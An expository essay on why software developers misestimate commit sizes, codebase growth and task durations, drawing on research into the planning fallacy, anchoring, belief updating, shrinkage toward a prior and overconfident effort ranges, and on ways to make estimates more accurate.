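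The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own plans to go better than similar plans have gone before. Researchers who study it think that people mostly fail to use what they remember. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), students expected to finish their theses in 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. In other studies, participants who thought aloud while predicting talked mainly about their plans, and they attributed earlier delays to one-off causes. Their optimism disappeared when the researchers told them to connect relevant past experience with the prediction.

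Griffin and Buehler replied to the memory account in a comment, *Biases and fallacies, memories and predictions* (2005). Their earlier experiments with Ross pose a serious difficulty for that account. Students' predictions stopped being optimistic when they drew on their memories, so they must have remembered something useful about their delays. This could not have happened if their memories had been as optimistic as their predictions. But a student may well remember missing a deadline and still misremember how many hours the work took, so both accounts could be right about different tasks.

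*Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008) reports three experiments that gave people the true durations of past tasks. Predictions improved in all three. The improvement could have come from correcting false memories or from drawing attention to past durations that people might otherwise have ignored.

If the planning-fallacy researchers are right, developers hardly think about the past when they forecast a task, so past experience is unlikely to anchor their forecasts. The plan for the new task is a more likely anchor. Experience is a more plausible anchor for questions such as how large commits are or how long code lasts, where there is no plan to think about.

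### When the codebase grows quickly

Old experience should mislead most when the thing a developer remembers has since grown exponentially, meaning by the same percentage in each period. In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people such series and asked them to continue them. The true series followed

*y* = *e*^(*bx*)

where *b* sets the rate of growth. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a follow-up study, summarises their result. People continued the series as though the growth rate were *βb*, with *β* typically below 0.2. At 0.2, five real doublings look like one.

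A codebase that had 100,000 lines three years ago and has doubled every year now has 800,000. With a *β* of 0.2, a developer who remembers the old figure exactly and knows that the codebase has been growing would estimate about 152,000. In the follow-up, seeing more of the series also did not improve the answers, so a developer who had watched the growth for longer might do no better.

*Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) found similar errors in estimates of how epidemics grow. People who learned that infections were growing by 26 percent a day gave a median estimate of 15,000 cases, when the right answer was 999,253. Others learned that infections doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate, and their median estimate was 256,000.

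Anchoring on the starting figure would explain these answers, but so would the difficulty of compounding percentages mentally. People gave better answers with doubling times, which suggests that the arithmetic is at least part of the problem. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) found that people also did considerably better with decreasing series. None of these studies asked developers about code, and the predicted error would be small for a codebase that grows by a few percent a year.

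### What would show that past experience is the anchor?

The developer surveys only suggest anchoring, because the researchers didn't vary the anchor. Beller and colleagues started the slider at 50 for everyone, and Klever could only compare people who already had different past experience. Riehle and colleagues didn't ask which commits their respondents were thinking of.

To test directly whether past experience anchors estimates, researchers could ask a random half of developers to describe a small change they once made, and the other half a large one. Everyone would then estimate the typical commit size in their current codebase. The examples would come from the developers' own memories, so the researchers would not be hinting at an answer. A higher average estimate in the group that recalled a large change would show that the remembered change affects the estimate.

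That result could still be due to availability, since the groups would be thinking of different examples. A stricter version would have every developer describe both changes, in random order. If the order alone affected the answers, a biased set of examples could not fully explain them, and anchoring on the first or last example would be a much more likely explanation.

*The least likely of times* (2005) used recall in a similar way to study how people expect to feel about future events. It asked some participants to recall any instance of an event and others to recall an unusual one. Both groups recalled equally unusual instances, but only those free to choose any instance made extreme forecasts. Those who knew their example was unusual seem to have allowed for it. Developers might do the same if a survey first asked them for the strangest commit they could remember.

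Researchers could also check whether errors follow each person's history. They would need the typical commit size in a developer's current codebase and in the previous one, and could fit

log(estimate) = *a* + *b* × log(current size) + *c* × log(previous size)

A *c* above zero means that developers from projects with larger commits give higher estimates for the same codebase. If *c* were 0.3, a developer whose last project had a typical commit of 64 lines would give an estimate 1.9 times as high as one whose last project had a typical commit of 8 lines.

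This is weaker evidence than an experiment. Developers who have just changed jobs may know only their old codebase, in which case their knowledge is out of date but relying on it is sensible. Researchers could distinguish anchoring from out-of-date knowledge by showing everyone recent figures from part of the current codebase and asking again. Out-of-date knowledge should then no longer affect the answers, but an anchor probably still would to some extent.

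METR could have tested for anchoring in its trial by asking only a random half of the developers for a forecast. If the other half had later reported a much smaller time saving than 20 percent, the forecast would be the likely anchor. With 16 developers, the comparison would have been too imprecise to show much, but a larger trial could include it with almost no extra work.

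## What does research on conservative estimation predict?

Riehle and colleagues conflate two explanations when they speculate about why their respondents misjudged commit sizes. Commits may have become smaller over the years, so that developers were remembering larger ones, or people may hesitate to give extreme answers and remain "conservative estimators". If commits had only become smaller, developers with old memories should have overestimated the mean as well as the mode, but they put the mean about nine times too low. A reluctance to give extreme answers could account for both errors.

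"Conservative" has at least three meanings, though, and each predicts a different pattern of errors.

| Meaning | When it can occur | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatism: updating too little | Someone holds a belief and then sees evidence | The new belief stays too close to the old one |
| Regressive estimation: squeezing estimates toward the middle | Someone estimates quantities of different sizes | Small quantities come out too high and large ones too low |
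| Deliberate caution: stating a safer figure than one believes | An error in one direction costs more | Errors lean toward the cheaper side, whatever the size |

### Updating too little

Psychologists first studied conservatism with bags of poker chips. One bag holds 700 red and 300 blue chips, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants then estimate how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

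Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer in a few steps. The odds start at 1 to 1. A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag, so each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same number. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, which leaves

odds = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6

or a probability of 29.6 / 30.6, about 0.97. Most people say 0.7 to 0.8.

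A single red chip would justify an answer of 0.7, so someone who gives that answer has treated evidence worth four chips as if it were worth one. An answer of 0.8 corresponds to about 1.6 chips. Both fit the rule of thumb in Edwards (1968), *Conservatism in human information processing*, that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should. Edwards thought the main cause was that people understand what each chip means but combine the evidence from several chips badly. Another possibility is that people who answer 0.7 are just repeating the share of red chips in the bag.

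Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that conservatism stayed about the same as people saw more data, and that it decreased when each chip provided less evidence about which bag it came from.

Slow updating of this kind poorly explains the answers about commit sizes. Suppose a developer has seen 1,000 commits and learns from them at the slowest rate in Edwards's range, so that they learn as much as they should have from 200. In the Ohloh data, about 12 percent of commits changed one line and about 1 percent changed exactly 20. Of 200 commits, then, about 24 would change one line and about 2 would change 20, which is easily enough to tell which size is more common. A developer who still answers "20" has probably never treated those commits as evidence about size.

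It is also unclear whether the developers in METR's first trial were being conservative when they kept believing that AI had saved them time. Their tasks were few and varied, so they provided only weak evidence, and updating by Bayes' theorem would not have changed that belief much either.

Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) found in an experiment that people who overrate the accuracy of their beliefs update them less, and that people respond less to information when it costs more to obtain. Developers can look up commit sizes with little effort, but they will only do so if it occurs to them that they might be wrong.

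### Why people sometimes update too much

For decades, most experiments supported Edwards's view. A 2019 review by the economist Daniel Benjamin concluded that people mostly change their beliefs too little in response to evidence. In the standard experiment, people see one piece of evidence and choose between two possibilities. But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) noticed, in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, that none of the experiments of this kind in Benjamin's review had used evidence that was right less than 60 percent of the time.

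They filled the gap by showing 500 participants a card from one of two decks and asking how likely the card was to have come from each. By changing the mix of suits, they varied the evidence from almost worthless (right 50.5 percent of the time) to very strong (right about 95 percent of the time). Participants updated too little when the card was right at least two thirds of the time, as in the older experiments. When it was right less than 60 percent of the time, they updated too much, and they treated the weakest cards as if they were twice as informative as they were.

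If *p* is how often a card is right, its strength is *S* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The average response followed the curve

perceived strength = 0.88 × *S*^0.76

If a card is right 55 percent of the time, people should estimate a probability of 55 percent, but on this curve they estimate about 56.5 percent. If it is right 90 percent of the time, they estimate only about 83 percent. Their average estimate is correct when the card is right 64 percent of the time.

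Bags and decks are artificial, so in the published version of the paper Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) added a study of 500 basketball fans, who estimated a team's chance of winning before and after it scored. The fans changed their estimates too much after a basket in the first quarter, which is weak evidence of who will win, and too little after one in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and in options on the American stock market also moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near.

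The proposed explanation is that people usually know which way a piece of evidence points but only roughly how strong it is, so they treat it as closer to moderate strength than it is. The pattern was more pronounced among people who said they were less certain of their answers. This measure of certainty was adapted from Enke and Graeber (2023), who had linked the same kind of uncertainty to underreaction to strong evidence.

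If developers behave like this, they will give too much weight to one botched bug fix and too little to a count over thousands of commits. Nobody seems to have tested this on developers, but the card experiment is suggestive. When participants could buy cards before guessing, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is also limited by its assumption that people pay attention to the evidence and can see which way it points. METR's developers may not have been able to do this.

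The wording of the question can even reverse the error. In a study by Fan, Liang and Peng, described in Carnegie Mellon University's *Economists Examine How People Infer, Revise Beliefs in Face of New Information*, people given the same evidence underreacted when inferring a hidden state and overreacted when forecasting an outcome that depended on it. By analogy, a team whose last release was late might hardly change its opinion of how slow it is in general, yet add far too much time to its forecast for the next release.

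*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) presents a model that covers several of these results. In the model, people start with an expectation based on experience and adjust it only partly, depending on which features of the evidence they notice. Neglecting one feature produces the familiar pattern of overreaction to weak evidence and underreaction to strong evidence, while neglecting several can produce overreaction to both. The model closely resembles anchoring on past experience, so it is hard to treat anchoring and conservatism as rival explanations.

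### Squeezing estimates toward the middle

Regressive estimation needs no new evidence. People just have to estimate several quantities of different sizes.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. People overestimated rare causes such as botulism and underestimated common ones such as stroke. They also gave higher estimates for dramatic causes than for quiet ones. For example, they thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

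People do the same with shares of a population. In a YouGov poll, Americans estimated on average that 30 percent of adults are gay or lesbian and 21 percent are transgender. The true figures were 3 percent and 0.6 percent. YouGov repeated part of the poll with 3,906 people in 2025, and respondents again greatly overestimated the size of small groups.

A simple formula describes the pattern:

log(estimate) = *w* × log(true value) + (1 − *w*) × log(prior value)

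The prior is what someone would answer if they knew nothing about the particular case, and *w* is the weight they give to what they do know. The estimate equals the true value when *w* is 1 and the prior when *w* is 0. With a prior of 32 lines and a *w* of 0.5, a developer will estimate that a 2-line commit has 8 lines and a 512-line commit has 128. When a line is fitted to the logarithms of the estimates against those of the measured values, *w* is its slope, and the prior is the value where it crosses the line of perfect estimates.

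The curve for the card experiment can be rewritten as the same formula, with a *w* of 0.76 and a prior equal to the strength of a card that is right 64 percent of the time.

Percentages cannot exceed 100, so for shares the formula uses the logarithm of the odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), in place of the logarithm of the amount. Fitting it to YouGov's average answers for gay and lesbian adults and for transgender adults gives a *w* of about 0.29 and a prior of about 56 percent. The formula then predicts an average answer of 32 percent for bisexual adults, whose true share was 4 percent. The actual average was 29 percent. This isn't a hard test, because 4 percent is close to the true share of gay and lesbian adults, 3 percent, but the formula could have failed it.

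*Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) tested the formula much more thoroughly on two large surveys. One survey asked 11,527 people in 14 countries about groups such as immigrants, Christians and the unemployed. Respondents overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones in 95 of 98 cases. Their answers were typically 17 percentage points away from the true shares, but only 6 points away from the formula's predictions.

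An answer is therefore surprising only if it differs from what the formula predicts. Respondents in every country overestimated immigration, in some cases by a factor of eight, but most countries' estimates were still lower than the formula predicts for a group of that size. Commentators had blamed the overestimates on fear or the media. Similarly, before we say that developers overestimate one-line commits because large ones are more memorable, we should check how far they overestimate other small quantities.

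Landy and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from how people handle uncertainty rather than from misinformation about particular groups. This is fair, but the researchers also say that people rely on the prior because they are unsure, so a low *w* is still a sign that respondents know little. The analysis also used the average answer in each country, so it cannot show how any one person arrived at their own answer.

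Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that shrinkage toward a prior doesn't fully explain why people overestimate minorities. They showed people sets of faces, 45 percent of which were Black, and the average estimate was above 50 percent. If people expect a minority to be less than half of the total, shrinkage toward that expectation can't produce an estimate above half. People also overestimated a group that made up 25 percent of the faces more when that group was Black than when it was White. Kardosh and Sklar attribute both results to salience, meaning that some faces attract more attention and are easier to remember, but they accept that shrinkage probably contributes too. A 300-line rewrite may similarly attract more attention than other commits and be easier to remember.

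### Why shrinkage can be sensible

Shrinkage is the right response to poor information. Landy and colleagues give the example of a person who sees three trees of an unfamiliar species, all of them enormous. The species may be tall, or those three trees may be unusual, so the best guess for the species' average height is somewhere between the height of those three and the average for trees in general.

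The best weight depends on how reliable the information is. If true values and errors both follow bell curves on the logarithmic scale,

*w* = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Suppose the two variances are equal, so that *w* is 0.5. A developer has a vague impression that changes to a certain file usually have 8 lines. The typical figure across files is 32, so the best estimate is 16. Over many files, shrinking estimates this way halves the average squared error on the log scale compared with trusting each impression.

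Shrinking estimates toward the average creates a bias that depends on size. The developer will on average overestimate the files with the smallest changes and underestimate those with the largest, even though their estimates are as accurate overall as the information allows. So finding that developers overestimate small quantities does not by itself show that they reason badly. We would also need to know how good their information was, and whether they shrank their estimates more than it justified.

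### How noise can look like conservatism

Random error can also make answers regressive, even when nobody is shrinking their estimates toward the middle. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed this for probabilities in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*. Some researchers had averaged the probabilities people stated for events of known probability, and found that the averages were too close to the middle. Others had counted how often people were right when they stated, say, 90 percent, and found that the statements were too extreme. Erev and colleagues found that the same answers could show both errors, and that random error in the answers could produce both.

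In an invented example, developers estimate the sizes of three files, which have 10, 100 and 1,000 lines. For each file, a third of the answers would be ten times too low, a third would be right and a third would be ten times too high. But all the developers believe that files have between 10 and 1,000 lines, so anyone whose answer would fall outside that range gives the nearest limit instead.

| True size (lines) | Answers | Geometric mean of the answers |
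|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, 10, 100 | 22 |
| 100 | 10, 100, 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100, 1,000, 1,000 | 464 |

The answers look regressive when read row by row, since developers overestimate the small file and underestimate the large one. Someone who sorts by answer instead will conclude that developers exaggerate. Two of the three answers of "10" are for the file with 10 lines and one is for the file with 100, so the true sizes have a geometric mean of 22, and the answer of 10 is too low. By the same calculation, answers of "1,000" are too high.

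Limits of this kind are common in surveys about code. Nobody can answer that commits usually change fewer than one line, so nearly all errors about a mode of 1.5 lines must be upward. These errors would raise the average answer a great deal but should hardly affect the median. If errors scattered evenly around 1.5, about half of the respondents would still answer 1 or 2. But three quarters answered 10 or more, so noise alone did not produce the error.

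### Does shrinkage explain the answers about commit size?

Riehle and colleagues asked each respondent for three figures on the same scale, so their results can test the shrinkage formula. For open source, the median answers were 20 lines for the mode (measured at 1.5) and 50 lines for the mean (measured at 465.7). Two pairs of numbers are enough to work out the two unknowns:

*w* = ln(50 / 20) / ln(465.7 / 1.5) ≈ 0.16

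The prior comes to about 33 lines. Giving impressions so little weight would be best only for people whose errors were spread more than twice as widely as the true values.

The 90th percentile provides the test, because the calculation has not used it yet. The measured value was 261 lines, so the formula predicts

estimate = 261^0.16 × 33^0.84 ≈ 46 lines

The median answer was 200, more than four times as high. The closed-source answers give a similar result. The mode and mean imply a *w* of about 0.08 and a prior of 64 lines. These values predict about 75 lines for the 90th percentile, but the median answer was again 200.

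If all three quantities share a prior, no choice of prior or *w* makes the formula fit the answers. For any *w* above zero, shrinkage keeps the quantities in their true order. The measured 90th percentile is below the mean, so respondents' estimate for the 90th percentile should also be below their estimate for the mean, but it was four times as high. Giving each quantity its own prior would let the formula fit any answers.

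The answers make more sense if respondents pictured a whole distribution and read all three figures from it. In most distributions people encounter, the 90th percentile is well above the mean. For commits, it is below the mean only because a few giant commits pull the mean up so far. Someone who doesn't know about these commits will place the 90th percentile above the mean and greatly underestimate the mean.

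We can check how well this fits using a lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and has a much thinner tail than real commit sizes. With a mode of 20 lines and a mean of 50, its 90th percentile is about 100 lines. For closed source, with a mode of 50 and a mean of 80, the 90th percentile is about 140.

| Prediction for the 90th percentile | Open source | Closed source |
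|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage formula | 46 | 75 |
| Lognormal belief | 100 | 140 |
| Median answer | 200 | 200 |
| Measured value | 261 | 461.5 |

The lognormal belief also falls short, by a factor of 2 for open source and 1.4 for closed source, but it is much closer and gets the order right. It has no more free parameters than the shrinkage formula.

This is an after-the-fact reconstruction from medians. The median answers to three questions may come from different people, so perhaps no single respondent held this combination of beliefs. The choice of a lognormal curve is also somewhat arbitrary, and the respondents' choices among pictures of distributions do not settle whether it is the right one. Most chose the long-tailed curve for open source, but for closed source they divided almost evenly between that curve (33 percent), a bell curve (35 percent) and a curve skewed toward large commits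 (32 percent).

Regressive estimation therefore describes the errors for the mode and the mean reasonably well, but shrinkage toward a single typical number does not seem to cause them.

The shrinkage formula does no better with the estimates of testing time that Beller and colleagues collected. Those estimates were lower in the environments where developers tested more, and shrinkage can flatten the differences between environments but not reverse them. The reversal may, however, be due to chance.

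### How well people predict everyday quantities

Other research suggests that people know a good deal about distributions, including those with long tails. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum gave people a single fact, such as how much a film had earned so far, and asked them to predict the total. They asked similar questions about life spans, the lengths of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and the baking times of cakes. They then calculated the best possible predictions from real records.

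The best way to predict depends on the shape of the distribution. Life spans cluster around an average, so the best prediction for an 18-year-old man is close to that average, and the best prediction for a 39-year-old man is almost the same. Film takings have a long tail, so the best prediction is a multiple of what the film has earned so far. If one film has earned twice as much as another, its predicted total should be about twice as large. People's median predictions followed the right kind of rule in most cases and were often close to the best possible prediction. For pharaohs' reigns, people used roughly the right rule but overestimated how long reigns typically lasted.

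People can estimate long-tailed quantities well, at least film earnings. Developers do worse on commit sizes, perhaps because hardly anyone reports them, whereas newspapers report what films earn.

Even good group estimates don't imply that any individual knows much. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) showed that a crowd can produce near-optimal medians even if each member remembers only a couple of films or poems. A group could likewise estimate the 90th percentile of commit sizes well without any member knowing much about them.

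People also estimate averages well when they have seen the numbers. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2012) write that estimates of the arithmetic mean generally agree decently with statistical theory. For this they cite, among other works, a 1967 review by Peterson and Beach, which Riehle and colleagues also cite for the idea that people are conservative estimators. Both readings are possible because people can average numbers well and still be slow to change their opinions.

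But even perfect averaging would not give developers the right mean commit size. The largest 5 percent of the Ohloh commits contain more than two thirds of all the changed lines. A developer who remembers ten random commits has about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of remembering none of that 5 percent. The average of the ten would then typically be no more than about 150 lines, against a true mean of 466, so the developer would underestimate the mean even without being conservative.

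Researchers could ask developers Griffiths and Tenenbaum's kind of question about how long code lasts. This would be a good subject because a line that has already survived for years is likely to last longer than a new one. On the illustrative curve for a typical open-source project, half of all new lines change within 2.4 years, while half of the lines that have already lasted five years survive to an age of about 13.5 years. Developers who know how code ages should give very different answers for new and old lines, even if they can't state the average lifespan of either. The question is also closer to a decision they face, such as whether an old module is worth tidying up.

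### Which way will the error go?

Conservative developers overestimate values below their prior and underestimate values above it, so knowing that developers are conservative isn't enough to predict whether their estimates will be too high or too low. Suppose a developer's prior for a typical commit is 20 lines and *w* is 0.5. In a codebase where the typical commit has 5 lines, the developer will say 10, which is twice the true value. If the developer moves to a codebase where the typical commit has 80 lines, with the same prior and *w*, they will say 40, which is half the true value.

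Updating too little can also lead to either overestimates or underestimates, depending on what someone believed beforehand. Suppose one developer expects a new tool to save 50 percent of the time on a task and a colleague expects it to save nothing. Good evidence then shows a saving of 25 percent, but each moves only halfway toward that figure. The first developer still overestimates the saving, at 37.5 percent, and the second underestimates it, at 12.5 percent. Programmers overestimated the time saved in one trial of AI tools and underestimated it in another, which could also be explained by a shared prior somewhere between the two measured effects.

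Researchers need to establish the prior before they see the answers, because it can't be observed directly and conservatism can explain any error if the prior is chosen afterwards. They could ask developers what they would expect in a codebase they know nothing about, and then ask about their own. If the shrinkage account is right, answers about their own codebase should lie between that expectation and the measured value. Answers from developers who have worked on the codebase for longer should also be closer to the measured value, because they rely less on the prior.

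Deliberate caution is different, because the costs of being wrong determine its direction. Suppose a task is equally likely to take any time between 4 and 12 hours, so that the developer's honest expectation is 8. If each hour of lateness costs three times as much as an hour of unused time, the best promise is the figure that the task has a 75 percent chance of meeting:

3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

That is 10 hours. In a record of such promises, the developer would appear to overestimate, although the belief behind them is accurate. If the customer gives the work to whoever promises the shortest time, the same developer has an incentive to promise less and may say 6 hours.

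Respondents in the commit-size survey had nothing to gain from a high or low answer, so caution of this kind can't explain their errors. Caution is a much bigger problem for task forecasts, because managers turn them into deadlines. If a developer says "10 hours", we can't tell whether the number reflects an inaccurate belief or includes a sensible safety margin unless someone also asked how long the task would most likely take.

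## Which questions and feedback make developers' estimates more accurate?

A developer who says "10 hours" may be nearly certain or just guessing. A manager can find out by asking for a prediction interval, such as "between 7 and 16 hours, with 90 percent confidence". The interval is informative only if the developer knows how accurate their estimates are.

In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken searched more than 100 projects at six organisations for effort ranges they could check against the actual effort. About 30 percent of the projects had set a minimum and maximum effort for each activity, but only three of these had logged the actual effort in enough detail to compare. The estimators in those three projects thought the actual effort was very unlikely to fall outside their ranges, yet it fell inside them for only 33, 44 and 21 percent of the activities.

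Students in 13 projects aimed for a 90 percent hit rate and averaged 62 percent. They may have done better because their course had taught them about overconfidence, or because nobody expected narrow ranges from beginners.

People don't seem to give wider ranges when asked for more confidence. In another experiment, 105 students estimated the same programming task, and each gave a range at one of four confidence levels. The table shows the ranges' relative width, which is the maximum minus the minimum, divided by the most likely effort. The last column assumes that the 50 percent ranges had the right width and that actual effort follows a bell curve.

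| Confidence requested | Median relative width | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 3.1 |

Jørgensen's *The world is probabilistic and skewed* reports that professionals' ranges did not differ between 75, 80, 90 and 98 percent confidence. Someone asked for both a 50 and a 99 percent range would probably make the second wider, but managers usually ask for only one.

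Developers also have a reason to keep their ranges narrow. One told the researchers that very wide ranges would suggest a total lack of competence. The researchers then showed 37 software professionals the records of two invented developers, who both claimed 90 percent confidence. One gave narrow ranges and was right three times out of five, while the other gave wide ranges and was right four times out of five. Thirty-five of the professionals preferred the narrow estimates. A range of 5 to 30 hours is hard to plan around, but developers whose managers prefer narrow ranges have little incentive to give honest ones.

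### How to score ten ranges

In this invented example, a developer gives 90 percent ranges for ten tasks, in hours.

| Task | Estimate | Range | Actual | Inside? | Relative width | Actual / estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3–6 | 5 | Yes | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 8–14 | 13 | Yes | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 2 | 1–3 | 2 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 20 | 16–26 | 38 | No | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 8 | 6–10 | 7 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.88 |
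| 6 | 5 | 4–7 | 12 | No | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| 7 | 16 | 12–20 | 19 | Yes | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 10 | 8–13 | 6 | No | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 12 | 10–16 | 15 | Yes | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 6 | 5–8 | 11 | No | 0.50 | 1.83 |

The hit rate is 60 percent, so the developer is overconfident by 30 percentage points. If the tasks are independent, a well-calibrated developer would get six or fewer hits out of ten only about 1.3 percent of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

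The developer's ranges have an average relative width of 0.6. In nine of the ten tasks, the actual effort was between 0.6 and 1.9 times the estimate. Ranges with those limits would have a relative width of 1.3, more than twice the developer's average.

### Asking how likely a given range is

A manager can also choose the range and ask how likely the actual effort is to fall inside it. Jørgensen's *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 29 professionals estimated 30 tasks and learned the actual effort after each one. Some gave a range that they were 90 percent sure would include the actual effort. The others gave the probability that the actual effort would be between half and double their estimate.

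| Tasks | 90 percent ranges: hit rate | Half to double: average probability given | Half to double: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 64% | 73% | 67% |
| 11–20 | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| 21–30 | 81% | 71% | 73% |

The second question gave realistic answers almost immediately, while the first still produced some overconfidence after 20 rounds of feedback.

Two companies then tried both questions on real projects, randomly assigning each project to one of the questions. In 47 projects, estimators gave ranges that they were 90 percent confident would contain the actual effort, and 74 percent of the ranges did. In another 23, estimators judged separately how likely the actual effort was to be more than half of the estimate and less than double. They were 88 percent confident on average and right 87 percent of the time.

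Jørgensen suggests that the second question suits people's memories better. It is easier to recall that one project in ten took more than double its estimate than to work out a maximum from the same experience. Also, if the manager has chosen the range, a wide one can't make the developer look incompetent.

However, the new question did not make estimators better at telling which projects were the most uncertain. It also doesn't reliably remove overconfidence on its own, and it may work only for wide ranges, the only ones used in those tests. Gruschke and Jørgensen, in *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, asked ten professionals how likely the actual effort was to fall within ranges of different widths. On the first three tasks, the professionals gave an average probability of 56 percent that the effort would be within 10 percent of their estimate, and were right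 7 percent of the time. Even for a range from half to double the estimate, they were 94 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time.

### Asking for past errors first

Developers may know how wrong earlier estimates were but not use that knowledge. In Jørgensen and Moløkken's *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*, 19 teams at one company estimated the effort needed to build the same web system. Nine teams first recalled how far off the estimates for similar projects had been.

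On average, these nine teams said that 34 percent of similar projects had overrun by more than 50 percent. Yet the maximum they then gave averaged only 46 percent above their estimate, so by their own figures about a third of such projects would exceed it. The other ten teams gave almost the same maximum, 50 percent above their estimate.

Recalling past errors did raise the minimum, which averaged 88 percent of the estimate instead of 71 percent. That was reasonable, because the teams remembered hardly any projects that had finished well under their estimates. But the higher minimum made the ranges narrower overall, even though the teams had just recalled large overruns. The experiment can't show how many ranges would have contained the actual effort, because the teams only estimated the project.

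It seems safer to calculate the range from past errors than to rely on people to apply them. In Jørgensen's example, if a project is estimated at 1,000 hours and 90 percent of similar projects overran by 60 percent or less, the maximum should be 1,600 hours. For the invented developer above, this method would turn a 10-hour estimate into a range of 6 to 19 hours. Jørgensen reports that two field experiments confirmed the benefit of looking at past errors, but gives no figures. The past projects also have to be comparable, so a team that now leaves much of its coding to AI agents can't assume that its old errors still apply.

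### Comparing with similar completed tasks

Past durations can improve the estimate itself as well as the range around it. Jørgensen and Moløkken retell a case from Kahneman and Tversky about a team writing a school textbook. The team expected to finish a first version in 18 months to 3 years. The team leader then asked an expert among them how long similar teams had taken. The expert replied that most had never finished and the rest had taken five to nine years. This answer surprised the expert as much as everyone else.

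Basing an estimate on one similar task is risky, because that task may have been unusual. A government organisation based its estimate for a new software project on an earlier project that had gone exceptionally well, and the new project overran badly. Developers can reduce this risk by averaging the time for the most similar task with the typical time for a wider group. If the most similar task took 30 hours and tasks of that size usually take 18, the estimate would be 24. The typical time deserves more weight when the times of similar tasks vary widely.

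### Breaking a task into parts

Estimating each part of a task separately usually gives a higher total, so it mainly helps when people would otherwise guess too low. In one experiment where people guessed too low, separate estimates were 0 to 8 percent too low in total, compared with 13 to 26 percent for a single estimate. In another, with office tasks that people tended to overestimate, separate estimates were 9 to 10 percent too high in total, compared with 2 to 5 percent for a single estimate.

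People can also leave out parts of the work when they estimate. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 20 professionals to estimate a project that had taken about 2,400 hours. The software developers, who divided the work into the most detailed parts, estimated 665 hours on average, while the engagement managers, who handled contracts and customers, estimated 1,487. The researchers suspect that the developers' lists omitted activities that a comparison with whole projects would have included. A checklist can help. In one set of projects, estimates made with a checklist were 10 percent too low on average, compared with 38 percent without one, although the projects may have differed in other ways.

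Even with a complete list, adding up the most likely times gives too low a total, because tasks can overrun by much more than they can finish early. Jørgensen imagines ten features that will most likely take 10 hours each, and five supporting activities, such as testing, that will each most likely add 20 percent of the time spent on the features. The sum is 200 hours. But each feature has a 10 percent chance of taking more than 22.5 hours, and extra time on features adds time to the supporting activities. From the whole distribution, Jørgensen calculated a median of 284 hours and a 90 percent chance of needing more than 220.

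### Averaging several people

The median of several estimates is always at least as accurate as half of them, and often more accurate than most. But averaging only removes noise. All 20 estimates of the 2,400-hour project were too low, with an average of 1,088 hours. Bias accounted for about 86 percent of their average squared error, and averaging would not reduce that part. The project might have taken less than 2,400 hours if the company had done it again, but its leader reported no exceptional problems.

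Discussion helped somewhat more. The professionals then met in five teams of four and agreed on estimates that averaged 1,548 hours. Two of the five team ranges contained the actual effort, compared with two of the 20 individual ranges. The team ranges were no wider relative to the estimates, so the improvement came from more accurate estimates.

In planning poker, a structured form of such discussion, team members reveal their estimates at the same time, explain the highest and lowest, and estimate again. In one company, this reduced the median error from 50 to 33 percent. Revealing the estimates together prevents the first speaker's number from anchoring everyone else's.

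### Prompt feedback on outcomes

Developers rarely get quick feedback on their estimates, so Gruschke and Jørgensen set up a study that provided it. Five students each completed 14 to 18 small programming tasks in about a week. Before each task, they estimated the effort and judged how likely the actual effort was to fall within certain ranges. They learned the result as soon as they finished the task.

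On average, the students remained as overconfident as before. In their first five tasks, they were 50 percent confident that the effort would be within 10 percent of the estimate, and were right 16 percent of the time. In their last five, they were 43 percent confident and right 8 percent of the time.

Three of the five did show signs of learning. They had used an explicit method, such as checking how often earlier results had fallen inside the range. The other two relied mainly on what felt right. Interviews suggest that feedback has so little effect partly because developers often counted a near miss as a hit and dismissed very large overruns as exceptions.

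The ten professionals mentioned earlier completed five larger tasks on the same system. Their average estimation error fell from 74 percent on the first three tasks to 28 percent on the last two. This reduced their overconfidence, but their confidence hardly changed, which suggests they had learned about the system rather than about their own accuracy. Only one clearly lowered his confidence in response to the results.

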